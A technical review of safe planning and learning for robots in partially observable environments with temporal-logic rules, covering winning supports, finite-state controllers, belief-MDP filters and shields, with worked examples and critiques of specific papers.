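*REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) loosens the requirement for robots with continuous states. Its planner counts a belief as revealed when it is narrow enough and the latest observation has added enough information. In simulated patrolling and navigation, the method beat state-of-the-art planners by 17.0% to 47.4% on the main metrics. However, a narrow belief can still be wrong, so the exact theorems no longer apply. The paper's error bounds depend on further assumptions, such as that the particle filter converges to the true belief.

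### One policy for every possible state

Most environments are not revealing, but designers still need policies for them. They usually turn the rule into a reward and run an approximate planner. The reward then has to reflect the probability that the agent will keep the rule, given its current belief, and this probability is easy to overestimate.

Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look alike. In the first, the exit is on the left and an open shaft is on the right. In the second, the sides are reversed. Each corridor has a policy that reaches the exit with certainty, so a planner that evaluates the states one at a time assigns the value 1 to both, and then to the robot's belief as well. But the robot has to choose one turn without knowing which corridor it is in, so if the corridors are equally likely, it falls down the shaft half the time.

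Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, call this the common policy issue. They build their planner around winning supports, which are sets of states from which one policy keeps the rule almost surely, whichever state is the true one. In the example, {first corridor} and {second corridor} are each winning supports, but {first corridor, second corridor} is not.

To find winning supports, the planner starts from the product of the POMDP and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) for the rule. It works out where an agent that sees the true state could visit accepting states infinitely often, and discards every support that doesn't overlap with these regions. Among the remaining supports, it looks for groups that the agent can move around in without ever leaving. Finally, it checks each group in a model whose states are pairs (true state, support), and keeps the group only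 if every pair in it can reach accepting states infinitely often. Tracking the true state prevents the error with q₀ and q₁ described above.

This computation requires only the set of possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities, so shields that protect an agent during learning can also use winning supports.

### A reward that never promises too much

Zhou and colleagues define the reward of a belief b as the largest probability that b assigns to any single winning support:

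R(b) = max b(Θ), taken over all certified winning supports Θ contained in the support of b.

Here b(Θ) is the sum of b(s) over the states in Θ. The reward is 1 if the whole support is winning, and 0 if it contains no winning support.

In one of the paper's examples, the belief covers four states. States w and x form a winning support under action a, z forms one under action c, and y belongs to none. If the belief assigns probabilities of 0.35 to w, 0.20 to x, 0.15 to y and 0.30 to z, the reward is 0.55, for committing to the policy that works in w and x. Adding the probabilities of all states from which some policy can win would give 0.85, which no single policy is sure to achieve.

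The reward is a lower bound on the true probability of keeping the rule. If the agent commits to the policy for Θ, the true state lies in Θ with probability b(Θ), and from any state in Θ the policy keeps the rule almost surely. The policy might succeed from states outside Θ too, but the reward counts those runs as failures. Because of the undecidability results, no such method can count all of these successes.

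The automaton can lower the bound further. When states are visible, an LDBA's guesses don't reduce the best achievable probability, but when the state is hidden, an agent may never know which guess is right. Suppose a robot sits forever in one of two docks that it can't tell apart. It satisfies (F G dock 1) ∨ (F G dock 2) with certainty. But if the automaton has a separate jump for each dock, the robot has to choose one blindly, and if the docks are equally likely, its probability of satisfying the rule in the product is only 0.5. Zhou and colleagues treat the best probability in the product as equal to the best probability for the original rule. That is correct for visible states, but for hidden ones the probability in the product can be lower. The bound remains valid because the automaton never accepts a run that breaks the rule.

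Zhou and colleagues choose actions by adapting POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current belief and builds a search tree of histories. Each simulation tracks one sampled state and the support that the agent would compute. At every belief that contains a winning support Θ, the planner adds the option to commit to that support's policy. This option returns 1 if the sampled state lies in Θ and 0 otherwise, so its average over many simulations approaches b(Θ). The planner compares committing now with gathering more information first. In one example, committing immediately gives a certified probability of 0.1, while taking one more action first raises it to 0.73.

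### What the planner achieved

Zhou and colleagues first tested the planner on a small example that required it never to enter s₂ or s₇ and to visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often. The only winning support is {s₈}. The planner found a sequence of five actions that leads to s₈ with probability 0.8 and to s₇ with probability 0.2, then committed to the policy for s₈. This certifies a success probability of at least 0.8.

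They compared it with a 2020 method by Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, which rewards the agent for reaching any state that would be winning if the state were fully observable. That method stopped planning at s₃ and estimated a success probability of 1, but achieved 0 when executed. The example shows that an optimistic estimate can be completely wrong, but it was built to expose this weakness, so it does not show how often the failure occurs elsewhere. The certified policy still enters s₇, which the rule forbids, in one run out of five.

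The larger tests used three standard environments. In Hallway, a robot is unsure of its position and orientation. In Rock Sample, it has to find out whether rocks are good or bad. In Grid, it sees only its neighbourhood, and each move fails with probability 0.2.

| Environment and size | Rule | Probability found, by increasing size |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two layouts | Reach A, never enter B | 0.254, 0.247 |
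| Hallway, two layouts | Eventually stay in C | 0.707, 0.464 |
| Rock Sample, 4, 5 and 7 cells a side | Sample a good rock, then exit; never sample a bad one | 0.453, 0.326, 0.180 |
| Rock Sample, 4, 5 and 7 cells a side | Eventually stay at a good rock | 0.469, 0.455, 0.003 |
| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells a side | Reach goal 1, avoid traps | 0.689, 0.334, 0.272, 0.000 |
| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells a side | After any visit to goal 2, reach goal 1; avoid traps | 1.000 at every size |
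| Grid, 10, 50, 100 and 120 cells a side | Visit goal 1 infinitely often, avoid traps | 0.726, 0.530, 0.308, 0.058 |

The largest product has 43,200 states. The planner took about three minutes to build the reward for it and another three to search, which is fast for this kind of problem, but the probabilities on the largest grids are close to zero.

Part of the reason is the search itself. A run that visits goal 1 infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best probability for "reach goal 1" must be at least as high as for "visit goal 1 infinitely often". Yet on all four grids, the planner found a lower probability for "reach goal 1". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to that rule's larger automaton, which gives the planner more states to search. On the largest grid, the search also looked at most 250 steps ahead, but crossing from one corner to the opposite one takes 238 successful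 moves, or about 298 attempts on average.

The rule in the row with 1.000 at every size includes avoiding traps, so the robot can avoid traps forever with certainty, even on the largest grid. It can satisfy the rest of the rule by never visiting goal 2. The planner fails to certify that the robot also reaches a goal. For a designer who cares mainly about safety, these results are more encouraging than the zeros suggest.

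These figures are estimates because the planner approximates the belief with a finite number of sampled states, although it computes supports exactly. In the small example, 792 of 1,000 samples were in s₈, which gives an estimate of 0.792, while the exact value is 0.8. A strict certificate requires an exact belief at the moment of commitment.

### Controllers that can be checked before use

A planner like this one has to run while the robot operates. The alternative is to fix a finite-state controller in advance. This is a finite set of nodes in which the current node and observation determine the action and the next node. Combined with the POMDP, the controller produces an ordinary Markov chain, and software can compute that chain's probability of staying safe in polynomial time. Finding a good controller is harder. Methods that fix the number of nodes usually find only a local optimum,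 and no algorithm can always determine how many nodes the task needs. In the small example above, a controller with a single node can't succeed.

The problem is easier when the rule only requires the agent to avoid bad observations. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy stays safe with probability above α, some finite-state controller does too. A program that tries larger and larger controllers will therefore eventually find such a controller if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever.

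The theorem is right, but the printed proof makes one false claim, that a run can stay safe forever only if the agent at some point becomes certain that it can. Suppose a robot's battery is either sound or faulty, and a faulty one catches fire with probability 1/2 each hour. A robot with a sound battery is safe forever, but the agent can never rule out a fault, however many hours pass without a fire. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the belief concentrates on a winning support. Starting from even odds, the probability of a fault after ten hours without a fire is about 0.1%, so a controller can then act as if the battery were sound with almost no loss.

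CPLUS, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, combines sampling with model checking to find controllers. A sampling planner selects an action for each queried history. A learning algorithm generalises from these actions to build a small controller, and a model checker computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If the probability is too low, the model checker returns a set of unsafe runs. CPLUS then searches for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's and refines the controller there.

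In the paper's example, a robot must stay on a small grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right, and leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. After one correction, the method produces a four-node controller that moves right three times and then moves back and forth between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability at least 0.9³, or about 0.73. Bad suggestions from the sampling planner don't undermine the guarantee, because it rests on the model checker's final check.

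No tool was best overall in the experiments. One task requires the robot to move right 50 times and then down, so the controller has to count. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in about 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. On 20 random grids with a required safety probability of 0.5, a single node was usually enough. PAYNT solved 19 of these grids almost instantly, and CPLUS solved eight. A third tool, Storm, explored millions of beliefs on the same grids but could not guarantee any safety, because it had no safe policy for the beliefs where its exploration stopped.

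If a mission has a definite end, the designer can use LTL on finite traces, where a rule such as "collect the sample, then return to base" is complete once the robot is back. Zhou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kalagarla and colleagues that takes this approach. An ordinary finite automaton tracks the rule, and the agent only has to bring it into an accepting state once. Standard POMDP planners can work with that goal directly, without winning supports. Finding the exact optimum is still undecidable if the mission has no deadline, and the approach can't express rules without an end, such as returning to the charger again and again forever.

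### When the probabilities are unknown too

All these methods need the model. If the agent has to learn it from experience, hidden state can make the number of attempts grow exponentially. For example, suppose a lock has a code of 20 digits, each from 1 to 4, and gives no sign of progress until the last digit. The corresponding POMDP is small because its state includes only the position in the code and whether the digits so far are correct. But the agent can't see whether they are correct, so in the worst case it has to try all 4²⁰ codes, about a trillion. If the lock showed after each digit whether it was correct, the agent would need at most 60 failed attempts, three for each position.

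Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford proved a lower bound of this kind in 2016, showing that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the horizon in the hardest POMDPs. Sensors on real robots usually reveal more than this lock does. Methods that learn from a finite window of recent observations therefore assume that observations carry enough information about the state. The lock is even worse for a safe learner if wrong codes cause harm, because nearly every attempt is wrong.

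## How does learning on beliefs and an automaton work, and does it deliver safety?

Wang and colleagues aim to learn the highest-reward policy that satisfies a temporal rule about the robot's belief. Their method replaces the hidden state with the robot's belief about it and tracks the rule with an automaton. It then learns which actions are safe and which of those yield the most reward. Combining the belief and the automaton in this way is sound when the robot's beliefs are correct. But the learning method does not keep the robot safe during training, and some of its equations can classify unsafe actions as safe even after training.

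### Building the product

The robot from the earlier examples is next to a cell that is hazardous with probability 0.2. Its sensor reads "clear" with probability 0.78, and that reading lowers the hazard probability to 0.077, as before. Otherwise, the hazard probability rises to 0.636.

These numbers describe one transition of the belief MDP, an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its transition probabilities are

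P(b′ | b, a) = Σₒ Pr(o | a, b), summed over the observations o for which Bayes' rule turns b into b′.

The robot can always compute its own belief, so this MDP has no hidden state, although it has infinitely many visible ones.

Let b(unsafe) be the probability that the robot is in a hazardous cell. The iLTL rule G (b(unsafe) < 0.1) needs an automaton with two states, "kept" and "broken". The automaton reads the belief after every step and moves permanently to "broken" once b(unsafe) reaches 0.1. Each state of the product belief MDP is a pair (b, q) of a belief and an automaton state. For simplicity, suppose the robot stays in the cell once it has entered and can't detect a hazard from inside.

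| Probability that the cell is hazardous | Action | What follows | Best chance of keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Enter | b(unsafe) = 0.2, automaton in "broken" | 0 |
| 0.2 | Read the sensor | Probability moves to 0.077 or 0.636, automaton in "kept" | 1 |
| 0.077 | Enter | b(unsafe) = 0.077, automaton in "kept" | 1 |
| 0.636 | Enter | b(unsafe) = 0.636, automaton in "broken" | 0 |

Reading the sensor has a chance of 1 even though the reading may be bad, because the robot can then stay outside.

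Planners perform much better in practice when the automaton's state is part of the planning problem. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a robot to visit three goals in order on a slippery 10-by-10 grid. With the automaton's state in its search tree, the planner completed the task in 99.8% of tests, compared with 7.8% for a standard planner without it after the same number of training episodes. The robot could see its position, so these tests did not cover the belief half of the product.

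### Two values for every action

Wang and colleagues give each action two values. The reward value is the expected discounted reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The success value U is the highest probability of keeping the rule after taking the action:

U(b, q, a) = Σ P×((b′, q′) | (b, q), a) · max over a′ of U(b′, q′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next pairs. An action is permitted if its success value is 1, and the agent picks the permitted action with the highest reward value. In the table, a robot that gains by entering the cell must therefore read the sensor first.

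The threshold has to be exactly 1. If an action has success value 1, every pair it can lead to also has an action with success value 1, so a robot that starts safe never runs out of permitted actions. A threshold of 0.99 would let the robot take a new 1% risk at every step, and these risks add up over a run. The reward value must also be calculated using only permitted actions at every later step. Taking the maximum over all actions would include rewards that the robot could collect only by taking a forbidden action.

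There are infinitely many beliefs, so a table cannot hold these values. The method instead stores a set of vectors, as is usual, each with one entry per hidden state. Suppose entering a clear cell gives a reward of 1 and entering a hazardous one gives −4. Ignoring the discount, the plan "enter" has the vector (1, −4). The plan "read the sensor and enter if it reads clear" has the vector (0.9, −1.2), because the sensor lets the robot into 90% of clear cells and 30% of hazardous ones. If h is the probability of a hazard, the two plans are worth 1 − 5h and 0.9 − 2.1h. The value of a belief is the highest expected value that any stored vector gives for it. At h = 0.2, reading first is worth 0.48 and entering at once is worth 0. Below about h = 0.034, entering at once is better, because the robot loses more reward to false alarms than it gains by avoiding hazards.

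Each plan's value is a straight line as a function of the belief, and the maximum of these lines is a convex function. Point-based value iteration represents the lines as vectors and improves them only at a sample of beliefs, since each vector also gives a lower bound on the value at every other belief.

An exact update sums over all next states and observations, weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues replace the sums with samples, as Q-learning does. After each step, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the result it has just seen:

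new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · sampled result,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Over many steps, common results pull on the estimate more often than rare ones, so the learner averages over the probabilities without knowing them.

The paper proves that its updates converge and reports no experiments. Its case for safety therefore rests entirely on the equations.

### How a temporal rule becomes a reward

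The learning part builds on earlier work by the same group, in which Bozkurt and colleagues turned "visit accepting states infinitely often" into a reward that a learner could maximise when it can observe the state. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Every other step earns no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1 than γ_B.

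Suppose first that γ equals 1. Infinitely many visits then pay

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

while a run with only k visits collects 1 − γ_B^k. As γ_B approaches 1, any finite number of visits becomes worthless and the expected return approaches the probability of keeping the rule.

In the actual scheme, γ stays slightly below 1 and must approach 1 faster than γ_B does, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to zero. The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, a robot that returns to its charger every 100 steps forever earns about 0.91, close to the correct value of 1. If both were 0.99, it would earn only 0.016, giving the learner little incentive to keep the rule.

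With fixed discount factors, the return only approximates the probability of keeping the rule. A robot that charges 100 times and then never again earns about 0.63 if γ_B is 0.99, although it breaks the rule. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that when γ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to keep the rule. The threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner cannot calculate it.

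The scheme worked in two grid worlds, each with 100,000 training episodes. In one, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one, and each move had a 20% chance of going sideways. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of slipping into an unsafe cell, and the learned policy took a detour with no such risk. But training began with entirely random actions, so the robot learned which cells were unsafe by entering them.

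Rewards for accepting states are also rare, which slows learning. Hau and Abate add smaller rewards for progress through the automaton, chosen so that they don't change which policy is best. On the task with three goals, their learner converged in 75 episodes with the added rewards and 175 without them.

### The method needs the probabilities it is meant to do without

Wang and colleagues describe the environment's transition and observation probabilities as unknown. Their sampled update computes values without these probabilities, but their belief update applies Bayes' rule, which uses both.

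The faulty sensor in the earlier example misses 60% of hazards, not the 30% the robot assumes. The robot therefore computes a hazard probability of 0.077 and enters, although the correct probability is 0.143. More training doesn't help, because the automaton uses the computed belief to check the rule and so registers no violation.

The robot might notice that its readings don't match its model, which predicts "clear" readings for 78% of such cells, while the robot would get them for 84%. But it would also get 84% if the sensor worked as specified and only 10% of cells were hazardous, and then the probability of a hazard after a "clear" reading would be 0.036. The same percentage of "clear" readings therefore fits both a cell that is far too dangerous to enter and one that is safer than the robot thinks. Repeated readings of the same cell could separate the two explanations if the sensor's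 errors are independent, but the method doesn't include this step.

Learning the transition probabilities is much simpler when the state is visible, because the robot sees where each move ended and can count the outcomes. Hau and Abate keep a probability distribution over these unknown probabilities and update it from the counts. They plan on triples of the state, this distribution and the automaton's state, so the planner can consider what the robot would learn from an action. They say the 2021 method does not scale well to high dimensions.

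*Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the explicit belief with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step and learns action values directly from the history of observations. The method needs no sensor model, and it worked in simulated grid worlds, an office and a warehouse. However, the network's memory is not a probability, so it can't be used to check whether b(unsafe) is below 0.1.

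### Training is not safe

The algorithm restarts its sampling from beliefs it has reached before. A physical robot can't do that, because once it has found a hazard in a cell, it can't return to the situation in which that cell had a 0.2 probability of being hazardous. A simulator can, by drawing a hidden state from the old belief and running forward from there. So the algorithm seems to assume a simulator. Violations during training then harm nobody, but somebody must already have put probabilities into the simulator.

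The algorithm also explores by sometimes choosing an action outside the permitted set. For the robot at h = 0.2, the only such action is to enter the cell, so it breaks the rule every time it explores this way, and one time in five it meets a real hazard.

Removing this exploration would not make training safe, because the set of permitted actions depends on estimates that start out wrong. If all success values start at 1, every action is permitted until experience lowers its value, whereas no action is permitted if they start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0 and is updated only with successes reaches 0.995 after 50 updates but never exactly 1. The designer then has to permit actions with values slightly below 1, and small risks can add up again.

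Hau and Abate tested how much a learned model helps early in training. Before each step, a cautious version of their learner checks whether the chosen action is too likely to break the rule, and if so takes the second-best action. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, or about 13%. Results varied between runs by about 2.6 violations either way, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In the first ten episodes there was no gain, with about eight violations in either version, because the learner had no data yet and its model couldn't identify risky actions. The check also doesn't examine the second-best action, which may be just as dangerous.

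### The success value is not convex

Storing values as vectors works only if the value is convex in the belief. Wang and colleagues claim this for the success value as well as the reward value, but a small example refutes the claim.

The success value is not always convex in the belief. Suppose the robot sits in a cell that never changes and receives no information, so its belief that the cell is unsafe stays at h forever. Under the same rule, G (b(unsafe) < 0.1), the success value is 1 if h is below 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The value is 1 at h = 0.02 and 0 at h = 0.16, so a convex function could be at most 0.5 at the midpoint, h = 0.09, but the true value there is 1.

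This error can make the robot unsafe. If a set of vectors gives the correct value of 1 at both h = 0 and h = 0.09, then by convexity it gives at least 1 at every higher h, including h = 1. The robot would then treat a cell that is certainly hazardous as safe. If the vectors instead give the correct value of 0 from h = 0.1 upwards, their value at h = 0.09 can be at most 0.1, and the robot refuses to enter a cell that the rule allows.

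The reward value has the same problem once the rule restricts the actions. A vector for "enter" gives that plan a value at every belief, including beliefs where the rule forbids entering.

*Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) confirms the point, stating that the assumption behind value vectors does not hold for rules about beliefs. Wang also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

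Vectors do work if the rule is about the true state. For "never enter a hazardous cell", the plan "enter" succeeds with probability 1 − h, which is linear in h. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses this property. The agent doesn't observe the labels that the automaton reads, so it keeps a belief over pairs of environment state and automaton state. Standard solvers then compute upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of reaching a set of success states. Choosing that set is difficult because, as Zhou and colleagues showed, using states that win under full visibility can make the estimate far too optimistic.

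If a rule is about the true state, the agent may also be unsure how much of the task it has completed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles this for reward machines, which are automata that give a reward when they change state. The agent keeps a belief over the machine's states and receives the expected reward. Suppose the first visit to A gives a reward of 1. If the agent enters a room that counts as A with probability 0.8, it receives 0.8. If it then enters a different room that counts as A with an independent probability of 0.5, it receives another 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The total of 0.9 is the probability that it has visited A. A rule about beliefs avoids this problem because the agent knows exactly what its automaton is reading, but the rule concerns only what the agent believes.

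### One visit is not infinitely many

Wang and colleagues set the success value to 1 at every accepting state of the automaton. But a Büchi automaton accepts a run only if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. If the task is "keep returning to the charger", a robot that has charged once would have a success value of 1 even if a locked door then kept it from ever charging again. The reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues avoids this because it gives only 1 − γ_B for a single visit.

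For a safety rule, the state "kept" is accepting, because a run that stays there forever keeps the rule. Setting its value to 1 makes an action's success value just the probability of not breaking the rule on the next step. Suppose a robot loses its position signal in a tunnel, and b(unsafe) rises from 0.05 to 0.09 and then to 0.13 whatever it does. At 0.05, driving on has a success value of 1, because the next belief is still below the limit of 0.1. The correct value is 0, because at 0.09 every action breaks the rule, so the robot has no permitted action left.

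Removing the condition leaves another problem, because the equation for U has no discount and can have several solutions. It can't have a discount, because an action that succeeds only several steps later would then never have a value of exactly 1. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with visible states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state that repeats forever, and another leads to a non-accepting state that also repeats forever. The equation for the second loop only requires its value to equal itself, so any number satisfies it. If the learner gives that loop a value of 2, it chooses the loop even though it never satisfies the rule.

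The solution with value 1 everywhere is the most harmful for a filter that permits actions of value 1, because the filter then permits everything. Bozkurt and colleagues had already noted that undiscounted Q-learning can't lower any value in this situation if all values start at 1. Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution becomes unique and correct if the learner fixes the value at 0 in every set of states that the run can never leave and contains no accepting state. The learner can identify some of these sets, such as "broken", from the automaton alone. Others depend on the environment, such as a locked room without a charger, and finding them requires a map of the possible transitions.

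### A robot can put off its duties forever

Suppose all the success values are correct. For a safety rule, the filter then permits only actions that lead to pairs from which the robot can keep the rule with certainty, so the robot never reaches "broken".

The filter alone does not enforce a liveness rule. For example, a rule might require the robot to "eventually be at least 90% sure of having reached A". If the robot can always get there later, waiting has success value 1 at every step. If waiting also saves energy, it may have the highest reward value at every step too. In that case the robot waits forever and breaks the rule, although the filter permitted each action. The example rule in the 2021 paper is also a liveness rule, because it requires the belief to settle eventually in the right region, so the filter doesn't enforce it.

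A deadline turns the duty to reach A into a safety rule. If the robot must be confident of having reached A within 20 steps, the success value of waiting drops below 1 once too little time is left. But if each move fails with probability 0.1, no route is certain to arrive within 20 steps, so the success value is below 1 from the start and the filter permits no action. Another remedy is a fairness condition, which forces the agent to try certain actions repeatedly.

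### What later work repairs

Xuan and Wang keep the product belief MDP but replace most of what was built on it. They allow only co-safe rules, which a finite run can satisfy permanently. One visit to an accepting state is enough to satisfy such a rule, so giving that state the value 1 is correct. They also replace the vectors with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind Zhou and colleagues' planner. This is feasible because each belief has few successors, at most 25 with the five actions and five observations in Xuan and Wang's experiment.

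The experiment simulated a drone on a 4-by-4 grid. The drone had to locate a moving target with more than 90% confidence before flying to a landing zone. It succeeded in 87 of 100 runs, taking 41 steps on average, and ran out of time in four. In the other nine, it must have broken the order rule by reaching the landing zone too early, since the task had no other way to fail. This happened even though the drone's model was exact. Xuan and Wang attribute the failures to randomness in the search, which used 2,000 simulations per decision. They prove that the chance of choosing a wrong action tends to zero as the number of simulations grows.

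The restriction to co-safe rules excludes G (b(unsafe) < 0.1), because no finite run proves that a robot will stay safe forever. A designer can still write "keep b(unsafe) below 0.1 until the delivery is complete", which covers missions that end.

*Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) addresses the other half of the original problem, earning reward while keeping a rule. The rules apply to the true state over finite missions and must hold with at least a chosen probability. The method solves a series of ordinary POMDPs, adjusting the weight on the rule each time, and bounds how far the result may fall short in reward and in keeping the rule.

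The final policy is a mixture of policies, and the robot draws one at random before each mission. Suppose a careful policy always keeps the rule and earns a reward of 5, a reckless one never keeps it and earns 20, and the rule must be kept with probability at least 0.9. If these are the only two policies, the best mixture uses the reckless one on a tenth of missions. The guarantee holds on average across missions, but on some the robot follows a policy that is certain to break the rule.

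| Method | What the rule is about | Probabilities | State | Safe while learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Beliefs | Described as unknown, but needed for the belief | Hidden | No |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | True states | Unknown | Visible | No |
| Hau and Abate | True states | Unknown, estimated from counts | Visible | Somewhat fewer violations, no guarantee |
| Li and colleagues | True states, with uncertain labels | Unknown | Hidden | No |
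| Bouton and colleagues | True states | Known | Hidden | Plans without learning |
| Kalagarla and colleagues | True states, finite missions | Known | Hidden | Plans without learning |
| Xuan and Wang | Beliefs, co-safe rules | Known | Hidden | Plans without learning |

None of these methods handles all four difficulties. The planner by Zhou and colleagues also needs a known model, and they leave learning without one to future work.

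A designer who has a reliable model and a safety rule can still use the 2021 proposal's product belief MDP and its filter, which permits only actions of value 1. The planner can compute the success values by fixing "broken" at 0, starting everything else at 1 and applying the equation for U repeatedly. After k rounds, each value is the highest probability of keeping the rule for k more steps. An action that still has value 1 is safe for k steps, which may not be enough in a long tunnel. The action is safe indefinitely if the robot can also, within those k steps and without breaking the rule, reach a belief from which it can wait safely forever, as it can outside the hazardous cell.

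## Can a learner avoid every violation while it explores?

A learner can avoid every violation while it explores if the designer can list every possible transition and observation, even without their probabilities. The filter in the product belief MDP needs exact beliefs, and therefore exact probabilities, to identify the actions with success value 1. A shield for hidden states instead uses the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in, which the agent can update from a graph of possible transitions and observations. The shield is in place from the first training step, and the agent learns everything else by trial and error.

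*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) used a shield for learners that see the state. The shield removes every action that, according to the designer's model, could lead to an error. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) extended the idea to hidden states in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, and Carr and colleagues combined it with deep reinforcement learning.

### How the shield works

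After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0 }.

The support update works like Bayes' rule, except that it tracks only whether each state is possible, not how likely it is. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it, whatever the observation, is still winning.

When the rule only forbids bad states, a planner can find the winning supports by elimination. It starts with all supports that contain no bad state, deletes any support where every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, a robot on an icy ramp may slide into a shaft whatever it does. The ramp is not a bad state, but the first round deletes every support that contains it, and the shield then blocks actions that might lead onto the ramp.

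After one "clear" reading, the belief rule let the robot from the earlier examples enter a cell with a hazard probability of 0.077, but the shield blocks that entry.

| What the next cell may be | Action | What could follow | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or hazardous | Enter | Robot in a clear cell or in a hazardous one | Blocks |
| Clear or hazardous | Read the sensor | Robot outside, cell clear or hazardous | Allows |
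| Clear only | Enter | Robot in a clear cell | Allows |

The robot's present sensor can miss a hazard, so the robot never gets to the last row and the shield never lets it into the cell, although 12 out of 13 entries would be harmless. If the sensor never missed a hazard, the shield would let the robot in after one "clear" reading, however many false alarms the sensor raised. Even one miss in a million hazards would be enough for the shield to keep the robot out. Shields built from sampled probabilities, like the one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, can accept such small risks.

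This caution means the designer doesn't need to know the sensor's error rates. The belief rule went wrong with the faulty sensor, which misses 60% of hazards, but the shield blocks the same actions with either sensor.

### Two guarantees

Carr and colleagues give one guarantee for avoiding bad states and another for also reaching a goal. Both assume the agent starts in a winning support.

To guarantee that a policy keeping to the allowed actions never enters a bad state, during or after training, the graph must contain every transition that can happen. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. The paper's introduction to this theorem states the condition backwards, requiring every transition in the graph to be real, but the formal definition is correct. The theorem also assumes that the possible observations are known, so the designer must include every possible sensor error too.

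The shield's guarantee no longer holds if the graph is missing even one transition. Suppose a robot is two cells from a shaft on a floor where it sometimes slides two cells instead of one, and the graph contains only the one-cell move. The shield allows a move towards the shaft because the graph shows no way to reach it in one step, and the robot may slide in. A slide elsewhere may do no immediate harm, but the support then omits the robot's actual cell, and the shield checks all later actions from the wrong place. The robot can detect the error only if it makes an observation that is impossible in every state of its support, which leaves the support empty.

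A designer who treats a one-in-a-million sensor error as impossible takes the same kind of risk. This may be sensible, but the guarantee then holds only while the error doesn't occur.

The graph must be exact for reach-avoid rules, which also require the agent to reach a goal with probability one. Suppose the graph shows that a side room's only exit is a door that sometimes opens when pushed, but the door is really welded shut. The shield may let the robot into the room, where it stays safe but pushes the door forever and never reaches the goal.

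This second guarantee also needs a fair policy, one that takes every allowed action infinitely often in any situation it encounters infinitely often. From every support in the shield's region, some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal, but the shield may also allow waiting, and it can't stop the agent from waiting forever. An agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions will eventually follow a successful sequence. If it does so with probability at least 1% in every 20 steps, the chance that it hasn't reached the goal is at most 37% after 2,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. This chance tends to zero, but the theorem gives no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

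Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise. This holds for ε-greedy training with a fixed ε, but designers often switch off random actions after training. A deterministic policy can then repeat a loop of allowed actions forever. The robot is still safe, because avoiding unsafe states doesn't depend on fairness.

A shield that blocked every action would also satisfy the avoidance theorem. Junges and colleagues exclude such shields by requiring every support in the shield's region to have at least one action certain to keep the agent in the region.

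### What happened in training

Carr and colleagues tested shields in the six grid worlds mentioned earlier. In these, the agent has to collect good rocks, cross a grid without running out of fuel, escape a faster robot, slip past patrols, intercept a robot before it leaves, or get through a maze of traps. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. The experiments covered five learning algorithms (REINFORCE, DQN, DDQN, PPO and a version of SAC with memory). REINFORCE, trained for 5,000 episodes, gave these violation counts, averaged over the six worlds:

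| Training with REINFORCE | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, because the shield had the simulator's exact graph. They confirm that the software works, but they don't test whether a designer could draw up a complete graph of a real factory.

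In the two removal experiments, the agent trained behind the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. After sudden removal, it broke the rule in about 47% of the remaining 4,000, compared with 63% for an agent that never had a shield. It had never experienced the blocked actions, so it had little reason to avoid them. In gradual removal, the shield applied with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The 27 violations partly reflect the time when the shield was still active, but the drop from 502 to 5 after learning suggests that the agent learned to do without it. It learned this by making some of the mistakes that the shield exists to prevent, so gradual removal suits rules that the agent may occasionally break.

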